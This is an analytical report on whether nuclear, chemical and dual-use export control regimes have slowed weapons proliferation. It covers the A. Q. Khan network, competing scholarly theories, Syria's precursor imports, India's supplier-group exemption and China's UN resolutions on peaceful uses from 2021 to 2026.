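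In June 2026 the United States and Norway brought more than 60 officials from 13 countries to Oslo. They studied regional cases and discussed what to do with a cargo after seizing it, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). New Zealand held the next Asia-Pacific exercise, Exercise Maru, in Auckland in November. Port security staff, customs officers and the armed forces tested their plans together there, according to Maritime NZ's *Keeping our ports secure* (2026). Ports are a sensible place to practise, since most of the cargoes that governments are known to have stopped were in port or on their way to one.

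## Did the supplier groups slow the spread of weapons? Evidence to 2020

The Malaysian factory that made the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* broke no Malaysian law by exporting them. Malaysia had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but none of the export control regimes, and its nuclear licensing law did not cover the parts. A. Q. Khan's network had ordered them. Khan had smuggled centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands in the 1970s, used them in Pakistan's nuclear programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network's exposure in 2004 gave researchers detailed evidence of how a seller could get round the suppliers' rules, and it intensified a long-running debate about whether those rules had slowed the spread of weapons.

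### How the Khan network got its parts

An account by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) drew heavily on what B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's associate in Dubai, told investigators. In 2001 Tahir offered a business plan to SCOPE, a precision engineering firm. Its permanent staff of about 30 believed they would be making parts for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, in grades that the police said needed no licence. It machined the metal on tools mostly from Britain and France, and sent 14 types of part to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

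A Swiss consultant whom Tahir had sent to the factory took back the drawings whenever workers finished a part, saying that he was protecting trade secrets. Malaysian nuclear officials who later saw photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

The Malaysian police were defending their country's reputation, so they had a reason to make the parts look ordinary. They also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not control centrifuge parts because it did not list them. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, replied that no member of the Zangger Committee could plausibly say this, because the treaty covers "especially designed" equipment. But Malaysia was not a member, so it could plausibly claim to have broken no promise.

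States inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group did little better. SCOPE was making only about 15 per cent of the components that the network meant to supply to Libya. Workshops in Turkey, which had joined the group in 2000, assembled centrifuge motors and the electronics to drive them, partly from European components. They shipped the goods to Dubai under false end-user certificates, according to Dawn. South Africa, a member since 1995, also had a secret factory. It had accepted the Additional Protocol, which obliges states to report exports of nuclear equipment to the IAEA, but Blackford doubted that its officials could have detected even a major transfer.

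Albright and Hinderstein (2005) likewise concluded that the network succeeded for years by exploiting weak export controls and recruiting suppliers, some of them in the group's member states. The Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2007) found that sentences in the completed trials ranged from fines to seven years in prison. It suggested that some governments had not cooperated fully because they wanted to protect their intelligence sources.

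Catch-all controls could have covered SCOPE's aluminium, but only if someone had warned a licensing office about the buyer. The aluminium tubes that Germany kept from reaching North Korea in 2003 were also unlisted, because the metal was too weak to meet the control list's threshold. In that case, German officials knew what the buyer wanted the tubes for.

Blackford pointed out that Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan if they could have bought from established suppliers, so their purchases from him do not in themselves show that the controls failed. Tahir told the police that in the mid-1990s Iran paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges, in cash that arrived in two briefcases. A government that could order new equipment openly would have had little reason to buy second-hand machines this way. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation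 Policy* (1994) had said that export controls could not completely block proliferation but made it harder. The Khan case supports that claim, but it does not show how many years the extra difficulty delayed Iran or Libya.

### What the trade figures show

Fuhrmann (2008), in *Exporting Mass Destruction?*, used statistics to test eight hypotheses about licensed American exports of dual-use goods to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. He expected governments to sell more to countries with which they had security ties and less to countries that threatened them. Democracies received significantly more, but countries that had or were seeking weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily receive less. The results varied slightly with how he measured exports.

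American licensing may still have been useful. His data cover only sales that officials approved, so a country could appear as a large customer even if Washington had refused it every item that mattered to a weapons programme. The United States also belonged to all the regimes that existed in those years, so its exports cannot show what it would have sold without them.

In a second study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He argued that suppliers offer nuclear help to strengthen allies and other useful partners. The data strongly supported this argument and gave very little support to the rival explanation, that suppliers were following non-proliferation norms. This casts doubt on the claim by members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that they apply the same conditions to everyone.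 But the study covered agreements rather than deliveries, and half of the period came before the group existed.

A direct test would compare what members and non-members sold to the same buyers before and after each state joined a regime. Customs statistics are too coarse for this, because one code can cover both the German firm's five-axis milling machine and simpler machines that need no licence. States also tend to join as their industries advance, so their exports of sophisticated goods may rise after they join even if the controls stop some sales.

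Illegal trade is even harder to count. In *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, Starks used governments' published cases of export violations to build what he describes as the first large sample of illicit technology transfers. Because officials publish only the cases they discover, the sample can show which routes smugglers prefer but not how much got through.

### Kemp on building centrifuges at home

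Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, thought most of this effort was aimed at the wrong problem. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, so a state could build one before anyone had a chance to object.

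He based this on the history of about twenty national programmes and on secret studies by the American and British governments. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins gives a slightly different figure in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where 13 of the 20 states that had built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

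The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes early warnings inside the US government that a secret centrifuge plant would "not be too difficult" to build. Officials responded by classifying the technology and controlling its export. Kemp thinks this worked for a while, but that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved.

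Kemp could study only countries that had started a centrifuge programme, so his cases would miss any government that dropped the idea because it could not buy the equipment. The successful countries also included Italy and Sweden, whose engineers had advantages that Libya's did not. And building a few working machines is much easier than running thousands together for months, as a plant must.

Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, stresses that Kemp did not want to abolish controls. Kemp accepted that they force a state to develop the technology itself, spend time on faults an experienced supplier would know how to fix, and settle for slower machines. Kemp's argument is therefore mainly about prevention. If effectiveness includes delay, he and the suppliers disagree less than the title of his article suggests.

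Libya tried to buy almost everything and still had no working plant after six years of dealing with Khan. Kemp attributes its difficulties to weak political and bureaucratic institutions, and adds that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. On this view, controls do most to slow the states that are worst at running a research programme. He argues that the others will stop only if they no longer want the bomb.

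### Gheorghe on competition among sellers

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, returned attention to the sellers. When many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can make them compete for the sale and get a lower price, better equipment and weaker safeguards. The number of possible contests grows quickly with the number of sellers, and a buyer with ten suppliers can choose four to bid against each other in 210 ways.

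She argues that great powers want to stop this, and that the best way is a cartel whose members all refuse the same sales. They can build one easily when one power dominates, less easily when two powers are on reasonable terms, and hardly at all when several are bitter rivals. She therefore expected nuclear weapons to spread fastest in the early Cold War, more slowly after 1975 and barely at all after 1991.

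To test this, Gheorghe identified the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, and enrichment or reprocessing plant, about 1,700 facilities. She compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of states that had the bomb. Ten states have ever acquired it, seven of them by 1974 and two more by 1990. After that, North Korea acquired the bomb and South Africa gave up its weapons, so the total stayed at nine.

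Her case studies give examples of this bargaining. In the 1950s India let British officials know enough about its talks with France to worry them, and obtained a better reactor design from Britain on easier terms. Romania played the United States off against France to get "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. It bought them from a French company in 1978, but then stopped buying nuclear technology from the West because suppliers had begun to insist on stricter inspections.

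The timing fits her theory, but ten states are too few to rule out other explanations. In *Article Review 136*, Early (2020) argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the institutions around it grew stronger over the same decades, regardless of the balance of power. He also suggested that suppliers learned from India's 1974 test that some technology was too dangerous to share.

Gheorghe's account of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has other problems. She calls the group highly effective from 1975, although it stopped meeting in 1978 for more than a decade. She also writes that one member of the cartel can block a sale by objecting. CoCom had that rule, but the nuclear suppliers did not, and Russia supplied fuel for Tarapur despite objections. She counts sales of whole facilities but not of components, which leaves out most of what Khan sold.

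Gheorghe argues at greater length in *Market of Doom* that latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq faced disciplined suppliers. Iraq is a doubtful example because its agents bought so much from Western firms before 1991. Brazil built its own centrifuges in the 1980s, which fits Kemp's argument better than hers.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Kemp and Gheorghe disagree most clearly about whether a well-organised state could enrich uranium if nobody would sell it the means. Kemp expects it to succeed after some delay, while Gheorghe expects it to fail in almost every case. To find out who is right, researchers would need to know where each important part of a new programme came from, and how long its engineers took to make or replace the parts they could not buy. Inspectors collected some of this information in Iraq and Libya, but only after the programmes had ended.

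Gheorghe's theory also makes a prediction that can be checked without secret files. If rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is weakening the cartel, suppliers should start selling enrichment and reprocessing plants again. According to Early, a sharp rise in such sales over the next ten to twenty years would favour her explanation over his own. If sales stay rare while the rivalry gets worse, the treaty or the suppliers' own caution probably explains more than the balance of power. If more states enrich uranium without any rise in sales, that would favour Kemp's view.

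Saudi Arabia, which Gheorghe described in 2019 as seeking both power reactors and enrichment technology from rival suppliers, could test her argument. The sale of an enrichment plant would be strong evidence for it, but a reactor sale would be weak evidence because the cartel never tried to stop those. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, argues that the United States is losing its dominance of the nuclear export market, and with it the ability to steer non-proliferation norms. Gheorghe expected this change in the market, but the result she feared has not yet followed.

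### Syria's chemicals and the Australia Group

Chemical weapons are a fairer test of supply controls than centrifuges because making them takes tonnes of raw materials. In reports to Congress in the years around 2000, the CIA said that Syria still depended on foreign sources for important production equipment and for precursors, the chemicals from which it made nerve agents. The Australia Group's members could therefore withhold goods that Syria needed.

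The Australia Group's controls began too late to stop Syria's chemical weapons programme from starting. Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament in July 2014 that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of one precursor in 1983, more in 1985, and several hundred tonnes of another in 1986. He thought Syria had probably used the chemicals to make nerve agents, including sarin. The 1986 sale came after the Australia Group had begun to meet.

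Licensing did not stop some of the later sales either. In 2013 the German government disclosed that it had approved exports of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006, including hydrogen fluoride, a listed chemical that can be used to make sarin. Officials had judged the stated civilian uses plausible, and the government said it had no evidence that Syria had misused the chemicals. The exporters had followed the rules, so preventing misuse depended on officials correctly predicting what would happen to the chemicals in Syria.

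Syrian buyers could also look for chemicals that the group did not list. Isopropanol is an ingredient of sarin, but it is so common in cleaning products that a general control would be impractical. In 2013 the European Union began requiring licences to sell it to Syria. Three Belgian companies kept shipping it to Syria and Lebanon without licences, and an Antwerp court convicted them in 2019.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material in 2013, so the Australia Group did not stop it from building an arsenal. The group may have delayed the arsenal or limited its size. To judge that, researchers would need the refusal notices that members sent one another about Syrian buyers, and Syrian records of what those buyers did next.

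### The exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope safeguards rule of 1992 cut India off from most foreign uranium. By 2008 India's power reactors were producing only about half the electricity they could have generated, largely for lack of fuel. The rule hurt India's civil programme, but it did not stop India from testing nuclear weapons again in 1998.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed in July 2005 to reopen civil nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civil plants from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent IAEA safeguards by 2014. It also promised to accept an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, follow the suppliers' guidelines and refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that did not have it. India kept the other eight reactors outside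 inspection and retained its right to make weapons.

All 45 members of the suppliers' group had to agree to the exemption for India. Members proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft at a meeting in Vienna in August 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, and they wanted trade to end automatically if India tested another nuclear device. Bush and his officials telephoned governments that had doubts. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly restated the promise not to test, which the remaining opponents could cite as a reason to drop their objections. The group adopted the exemption the next day. The text provides for consultations if a problem arises but does not automatically end trade if India tests.

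Supporters, including IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that the deal would put more Indian reactors under inspection than isolation had. Critics replied that states such as Brazil and South Africa had given up the option of nuclear weapons to qualify for this trade, while India would receive it and keep its arsenal. They also warned that imported fuel for the civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. The complaint about unequal treatment is hard to answer. India had told the General Assembly in 2001 that the regimes were discriminatory, but in 2008 it accepted an exception that named only India.

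The exemption is also hard to explain with Gheorghe's theory, which implies that the cartel should have been strict in 2008, when the United States was as dominant as it had ever been. Instead, Washington used its influence to loosen the group's central rule because it wanted a stronger partnership with India. Fuhrmann's finding that suppliers favour strategic partners fits this decision much better.

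### China and India's application

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. Its exemption already let it buy nuclear goods from members, but membership would let it help write the rules and block changes that might hurt it. China objected that India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposed that the group agree on criteria for all applicants outside the treaty before considering individual cases. Pakistan had applied a few days after India, so the proposal tied the two applications together. Later that year Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, tried to draft common criteria, but the members did not reach agreement, and India was still outside the group in 2026.

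Gheorghe writes that China favours admitting Pakistan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not India. Officially, China asks for one standard for both, which sounds fairer than the exemption the group gave India in 2008. However, the group considers whether a candidate has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but does not strictly require it, and France was a member of the group for seventeen years before it joined the treaty.

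China's own exports weaken its case further. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported that China joined the group in May 2004, shortly after announcing that it would build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. China treated the sale as an older commitment. It later made the same argument for more reactors, which other members did not think it had mentioned when it joined. Those members, including India's supporters, had no way to stop the sales, even though the consensus rule let China block India's membership.

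### Why outsiders copied the lists

Many governments outside the regimes adopted the regimes' control lists. Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines based their lists on the European Union's common list. Pakistan, which has not belonged to any of the regimes, passed an export control law in September 2004 and issued a list drawn from the regimes' lists in 2005.

Copying a list was the easiest way to comply with Resolution 1540, and it let exporters use classifications their foreign customers already knew. Donor governments also helped with drafting and training. According to SIPRI, programmes run by the United States, the European Union and others led many of the states they assisted to adopt the regimes' standards.

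Researchers have disagreed about why governments adopt export controls. Cupitt, Grillot and Murayama argued in 2001 that governments accept them as a membership fee for joining a community of Western states. *Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) gave more weight to capacity, meaning whether a government has the officials and money to run a licensing system. Capacity helps explain why a willing government succeeds, but it is less useful for explaining why a government that had resisted controls for years changes its mind.

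Malaysia was such a government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that it had tended to care more about economic growth than about the risk of trafficking, and it passed a comprehensive law only in 2010, six years after the SCOPE affair. A new prime minister, Najib Razak, wanted closer relations with Washington, and American officials offered political and economic benefits. Malaysia had long criticised the Nuclear Suppliers Group as discriminatory, so its adoption of the lists does little to show that it accepted the group's authority. The United Arab Emirates was under more direct pressure when it passed its law in 2007, a few months after the US Commerce Department proposed stricter licensing for countries through which goods were being diverted.

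SIPRI reports that members of the regimes answer the complaint that controls hold back development by citing studies in which countries with export controls also trade more in advanced goods. The causation may run the other way, since a country that already makes or ships advanced goods has more reason to adopt controls and more foreign suppliers asking it to. The correlation does at least count against the claim that adopting the regimes' control lists shuts a country out of high-technology trade.

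A government that copies a list also has no say in what goes on it. Blackford quotes the German researcher Harald Müller, who compared this arrangement to taxation without representation and expected it to fail. Blackford proposed a treaty on nuclear export controls, with every state adopting the Zangger Committee's list as a first step. He thought more states would accept that list because it interprets a treaty they had already joined. Malaysia, Pakistan and the Emirates adopted the longer lists without such a treaty, mostly for reasons that had little to do with who wrote the lists.

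## The General Assembly votes on export controls, 2021–2026

In 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses", taking up the complaint of countries outside the export-control regimes that they had no say in the regimes' control lists. The Assembly adopted it that December. Three more with the same title followed, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The resolutions revived a campaign that India had led with Resolution 56/20 in 2001.

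| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour, counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **76/234** | 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 48% |
| **77/96** | 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 54% |
| **79/80** | 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 58% |

The Assembly adopted the fourth resolution on 3 December 2026 (4 December in Beijing). China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said it had again passed with a high number of votes but gave no figures, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

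Better attendance accounts for part of China's gains between 2021 and 2024. The Assembly held the first vote on Christmas Eve because it had been waiting for a budget report, according to the United Nations' *Adopting 55 First Committee Texts, General Assembly Addresses Myriad Security Threats*. Twelve more states voted in 2022, and another seven in 2024. Even in 2024, China's share of the vote was slightly below the 59 per cent that India won in 2001. China gained mostly from states that had abstained or been absent, since the number voting against stayed at 53.

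### What the 2022 resolution asks for

The second resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), calls the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

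The Assembly's wording goes well beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where most of it comes from. The treaty uses "inalienable" for a party's right to develop civil nuclear energy. The treaty's right to exchange technology belongs only to its parties and covers only nuclear technology. The Assembly extended that right to every state, including those that never joined the treaty, and to every kind of technology. It added that states should not abuse the right for proliferation, but did not say who would decide whether a state had done so.

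The resolution refers to the export control regimes only as "non-proliferation control arrangements", which it says should be "transparent and open to participation by all States". Taken literally, this would let North Korea join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, read the refusal notices about its own buyers and block additions to the control lists.

The Assembly also wanted the arrangements to ensure that developing countries face no restrictions on the peaceful technology they need for sustainable development. If German officials refused to license the milling machine for a buyer in such a country, the buyer's government could cite this passage. That would not settle the old dispute over who decides whether a purpose is peaceful.

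All of this is in the preamble. The operative paragraphs, which contain the requests, are milder. The Assembly urges states to take "concrete measures" to promote cooperation and, in particular, not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. This wording is close to Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The request is "without prejudice" to states' non-proliferation obligations, so a government that considers its export controls lawful can comply without changing them.

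In 2021 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on undue restrictions and on how to balance non-proliferation with peaceful uses. In 2022 it took note of his report and encouraged states to continue their dialogue based on it. The Assembly asked him for nothing more, created no committee and put the subject on its agenda for 2024.

### The wording in 2024 and 2026

China rewrote parts of the text before the 2024 vote. SIPRI compared the two versions and found that China had sharpened the complaint about restrictions but softened the demand on membership.

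| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictions** | Undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist" | They are "increasing" and include "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" |
| **The regimes** | Should be open to participation by all states | Should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates"; states are using them as vehicles for the restrictions |
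| **Next steps** | More dialogue | More dialogue, and "formulating guiding principles as appropriate" |

The new wording on membership dropped the demand that was hardest to defend. A regime mandated to keep nuclear technology from certain buyers can claim that excluding them from membership is consistent with that mandate.

"Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN term for sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. Including it gave governments under American or European sanctions a reason to support the resolution even if control lists had never caused them trouble. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024), China took the language from summit statements of the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. Members of those groups would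 have found it awkward to vote against words they had recently approved, which may explain some of China's new support.

The proposal for guiding principles brought China's text closer to India's 2001 text, which had called for negotiated guidelines. China's version was weaker because its phrase "as appropriate" lets states conclude that no principles are needed.

The foreign ministry's account suggests that the main request of the 2026 resolution is much the same as in 2022. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reports that, after the First Committee approved the draft at the end of October, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said it urged states to promote cooperation and avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. Neither she nor Guo mentioned guiding principles. Guo referred to the rapid development of artificial intelligence, which the Assembly had not mentioned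 in 2022, and to a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries.

China may overstate what these texts ask for. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the First Committee that the resolution urged the countries concerned to lift undue export controls. In 2022 the Assembly only urged states not to maintain restrictions that were incompatible with their obligations, and exporters say their controls comply.

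### Regime members on both sides

China, Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and all four voted for the first three resolutions. Russia and South Africa also belong to the missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. India and Mexico, which each belong to three regimes, abstained every time.

Brazil and Argentina both abstained in 2022. Brazil voted in favour in 2024, shortly after chairing both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, while Argentina, which belongs to all four regimes, voted against. Yet both countries, when they chaired the nuclear group, had stressed that security must be balanced against the effects controls might have on states' technological and industrial development.

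Changes of government probably explain these switches better than any new evidence about licensing. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who wanted closer ties among developing countries, became Brazil's president in January 2023. Javier Milei took office as Argentina's president that December and aligned the country with the United States.

SIPRI lists 15 states that voted in favour in 2024 but not in 2022. Seven had abstained in 2022, six had not registered a vote, and two, Liberia and Nauru, had voted against. Nauru had broken relations with Taiwan and recognised Beijing in January 2024, which probably influenced its vote more than any dispute over dual-use goods. But Saint Kitts and Nevis moved from abstaining to voting in favour while it still recognised Taiwan, so diplomatic recognition does not explain every case. Four states that had supported the 2022 text did not support the 2024 one. Côte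 d'Ivoire abstained, and the Central African Republic, El Salvador and Papua New Guinea did not register a vote.

The votes are a poor measure of what governments think of the regimes, because a yes vote could express support for China, opposition to sanctions, anger about unkept treaty promises or an objection to the regimes themselves. Brazil and South Africa supported criticism of regimes they help run.

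### China's case

In its working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes peaceful use as part of a state's right to development, not a "byproduct" of its non-proliferation obligations. On that view, a state could claim technology without first proving it had met those obligations. The three weapons treaties do not support this view, since all of them set conditions for the importing state.

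The ministry's argument about the regimes is stronger because it relies on their own promises. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says nobody should unjustly hinder nuclear trade. Wassenaar's members declared that their arrangement would not impede genuine civil transactions. The missile regime has said it does not intend to obstruct space programmes, and the Australia Group has said the same about the chemical and biological industries. China presents its resolution as a request that the regimes keep these promises and explain why they need tighter controls on particular items. It argues that more dialogue at the UN could make the regimes more legitimate.

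The working paper contrasts the regimes with "a certain country" that wants to rebuild CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee. The phrase plainly refers to the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China and persuaded some allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. China also challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022.

China has its own export controls, and the working paper affirms every state's sovereign right to control dual-use items. On the day the Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution, the United States tightened its chip controls. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with both civilian and military uses. The standard China was asking others to accept would have required it to show that the ban did not unduly restrict peaceful trade. China could answer that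 the resolution is about developing countries, but the rule would then apply to its rivals and not to China.

### What other developing countries want

SIPRI concludes that support for China's resolutions reflected older grievances among developing states. Some concern how the regimes admit new members, but grievances over national export controls and Western sanctions may matter more. Developing states have also long argued that suppliers have not provided the technology promised in the three weapons treaties.

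Members of the Group of 77 also complain that bodies such as the IAEA divide their money unevenly between security work and programmes that help countries use technology. A country that needs radiotherapy machines or trained technicians might benefit more from additional help of this kind than from a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Some governments have tried to respond. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2022 review conference, a group of states began a "Sustained Dialogue on Peaceful Uses", which focused in its first year on nuclear science for water, health and climate change. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that year to develop a mechanism to carry out Article X, the treaty's promise of cooperation. The Assembly's 2022 resolution welcomed such efforts, including proposals for an Article X mechanism and for a plan of action on Article XI of the Chemical Weapons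 Convention.

### The Secretary-General's report and Australia's reply

The UN Secretary-General's report *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) reproduces replies from 32 governments and the European Union but contains no findings by the Secretary-General. Governments had about four months to answer. Twenty-one of the 32 belonged to at least one export-control regime. The other eleven were Cambodia, Cuba, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Nicaragua, Pakistan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Kenya was the only sub-Saharan African country to reply.

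China later pointed out that the report contained many specific examples of undue restrictions. But each example is one government's account of its own case, and nobody asked the exporter for its account or checked how the buyer intended to use the goods. Because few governments replied, the report also does not document the experience of most developing countries. Some may have had little trouble with export controls, while others may have lacked the staff to answer the questionnaire.

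Australia, which permanently chairs the Australia Group, explained in its reply why it had voted against the first resolution. It accepted most of the principles in the preamble but rejected the premise that the regimes discriminate against developing countries. It argued that the regimes make trade in sensitive goods possible, because exporting governments would be more reluctant to approve sales if they could not share information about buyers. It also wrote that there was "no evidence" that cooperation in a regime had ever led a state to refuse an export for peaceful purposes.

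That last claim is weaker than it sounds. Officials refuse an export when they see an unacceptable risk that the buyer will use it for weapons or divert it. If they misjudge an honest buyer, they block a peaceful sale but record it as a risky one prevented. The exporters' records therefore reveal little about how common such mistakes are.

Australia's warning about information is more convincing. If governments had to share their suspicions with every state, including those seeking banned weapons, they would share less. Licensing officers would then know less about each buyer and would probably refuse more sales to be safe. This argument applies to the 2022 demand that the regimes admit every state, but not to China's later request for public explanations of new controls, since a regime could often explain why an item matters to a weapons programme without naming any buyer.

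Australia also complained that the resolution threatened each state's sovereign right to regulate its exports. China has since denied this, and the 2022 text gives no body any power over national licensing.

Australia defended the nuclear, chemical and missile regimes but left out Wassenaar, to which it also belongs. The omission made its case easier to argue because the other three regimes exist to stop the spread of weapons that most states have agreed to ban or limit. Wassenaar covers goods used in conventional arms, which every state may lawfully own, and its lists include electronics and computers like those at the centre of China's dispute with the United States.

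As an alternative, Australia proposed that the UN help states strengthen their own export controls. It suggested a body with a narrow mandate to identify weaknesses and arrange training, modelled on the committees for Resolution 1540 and for the sanctions on North Korea. This could help a new exporter that lacks the information to judge foreign buyers, but it would not help a country that complains it cannot buy what it needs. Australia wanted the UN to discuss that problem in development forums, such as the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions.

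In 2024 some opponents were blunter, saying more or less openly that China had proposed the resolution because of Western restrictions on its trade. They also criticised "military–civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian industry to help its armed forces, as one of the main obstacles to effective multilateral controls. The United States argues that this policy obliges it to treat any export to China as a possible transfer to the Chinese defence industry. But as SIPRI notes, American officials have also spoken of using export controls to stay ahead of other countries in important technologies, which supports China's claim that the aim is partly economic.

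The opponents are probably right about China's main motive, and SIPRI reports that many states and commentators share that view. But this does not answer the arguments from Kenya or Egypt. The motive also raises a problem for China, because none of the regimes decided on the American chip controls. Opening the regimes to every state would leave Washington just as free to impose those controls.

### Do export controls hold back development?

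Opponents of the resolutions rely on the claims that export controls apply to less than one per cent of global trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The Chinese ministry's paper attributes both figures to an unnamed country, presumably the United States. If controls covered one per cent of trade and officials refused five per cent of it by value, they would block five cents in every hundred dollars of trade.

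China replies that this one per cent contains the most advanced equipment, and that most of the refused applications involve developing countries. The first point is a fair objection to measuring the harm by value. A factory that cannot buy one five-axis milling machine may be unable to make turbine blades, and so lose far more than the price of the machine. A buyer can also lose a contract while waiting for an approval that the statistics count as a success.

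China's paper does not provide the evidence its second point needs. China counts itself as a developing country. If a large share of the refusals involved Chinese, Iranian or Pakistani buyers, they would be weak evidence of how controls affect Zambia or Colombia, two of the states that moved to China's side in 2024.

The regimes' supporters also cite the correlation between a country having its own export controls and trading in advanced goods, but the resolutions are about controls that other states impose on a country.

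Changes to the control lists might offer a better test. When the Wassenaar states relaxed their machine-tool controls in 2012, some models stopped needing a licence while others still needed one. If sales to developing countries then grew faster for the models that no longer needed a licence, licensing had probably been reducing those sales. Manufacturers would have the sales records.

Sanctions complicate all of these comparisons because they can stop trade in goods that appear on no control list. Suppose a university in a sanctioned country orders an ordinary laboratory pump from a German supplier. The supplier needs no export licence, but its bank may refuse to handle the payment, or the shipping company may refuse the job because of the legal risk. The university does not get its pump, and a diplomat might reasonably blame Western export restrictions, but no change to the regimes would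 have helped. Eleven governments outside the regimes replied to the Secretary-General, and at least four of them (Cuba, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela) were under some form of American sanctions in 2022.

SIPRI reports that recent research found sanctions were often a bigger obstacle to technology transfers than export controls, and that supply restrictions were only one factor among many. It criticised the 2024 debate for concentrating on trade shares and refusal rates instead of how well existing technology-sharing programmes worked. On this evidence, the claim that the regimes seriously hold back most developing countries is unproven. The claim that they do no harm is also unproven, because nobody has published refusals by country and product or tracked what refused buyers did next.

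### What the votes have changed

In December 2024, SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had affected the regimes' substantive work. China was still taking part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the votes did not seem to have made it or any other member less willing to cooperate there.

The resolutions may have had more influence on how the regimes present themselves. A Swiss chair of the missile regime used visits and public events to explain how the regime works and that it is committed to not impeding legitimate trade. The South African chair of the nuclear group promised to work with outsiders on responsible transfers, with "special consideration for the needs of developing states". The European Union organised side events at UN and Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. These concessions were only in tone, and none gave outsiders a vote on a control list or a way to appeal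 against a refusal.

SIPRI recommended that the regimes go somewhat further by publishing more information about their work and giving outsiders opportunities to contribute. China requested something close to this after it dropped its demand for open membership. A regime could invite comments on a proposed list change without giving up its consensus rule or revealing its intelligence. The main obstacle may be political, because China could claim the participating states' concession as a victory.

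SIPRI worried more about states that support the resolutions but also apply the regimes' lists. If these states stopped cooperating with training programmes or updating their lists, buyers could evade the controls more easily. Albania and Montenegro moved closer to the regimes in 2025 by adhering to the Australia Group's guidelines, but both had other reasons to do so, including their bids to join the European Union. It would be more telling if a country such as Malaysia or the Philippines stopped following the European list.

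After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the three regimes that include Russia had difficulty reaching consensus. By the time the Assembly voted again in 2026, this was a more immediate problem for the regimes than China's resolutions.

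## Russia blocks the Wassenaar Arrangement and states act without it, 2022–2026

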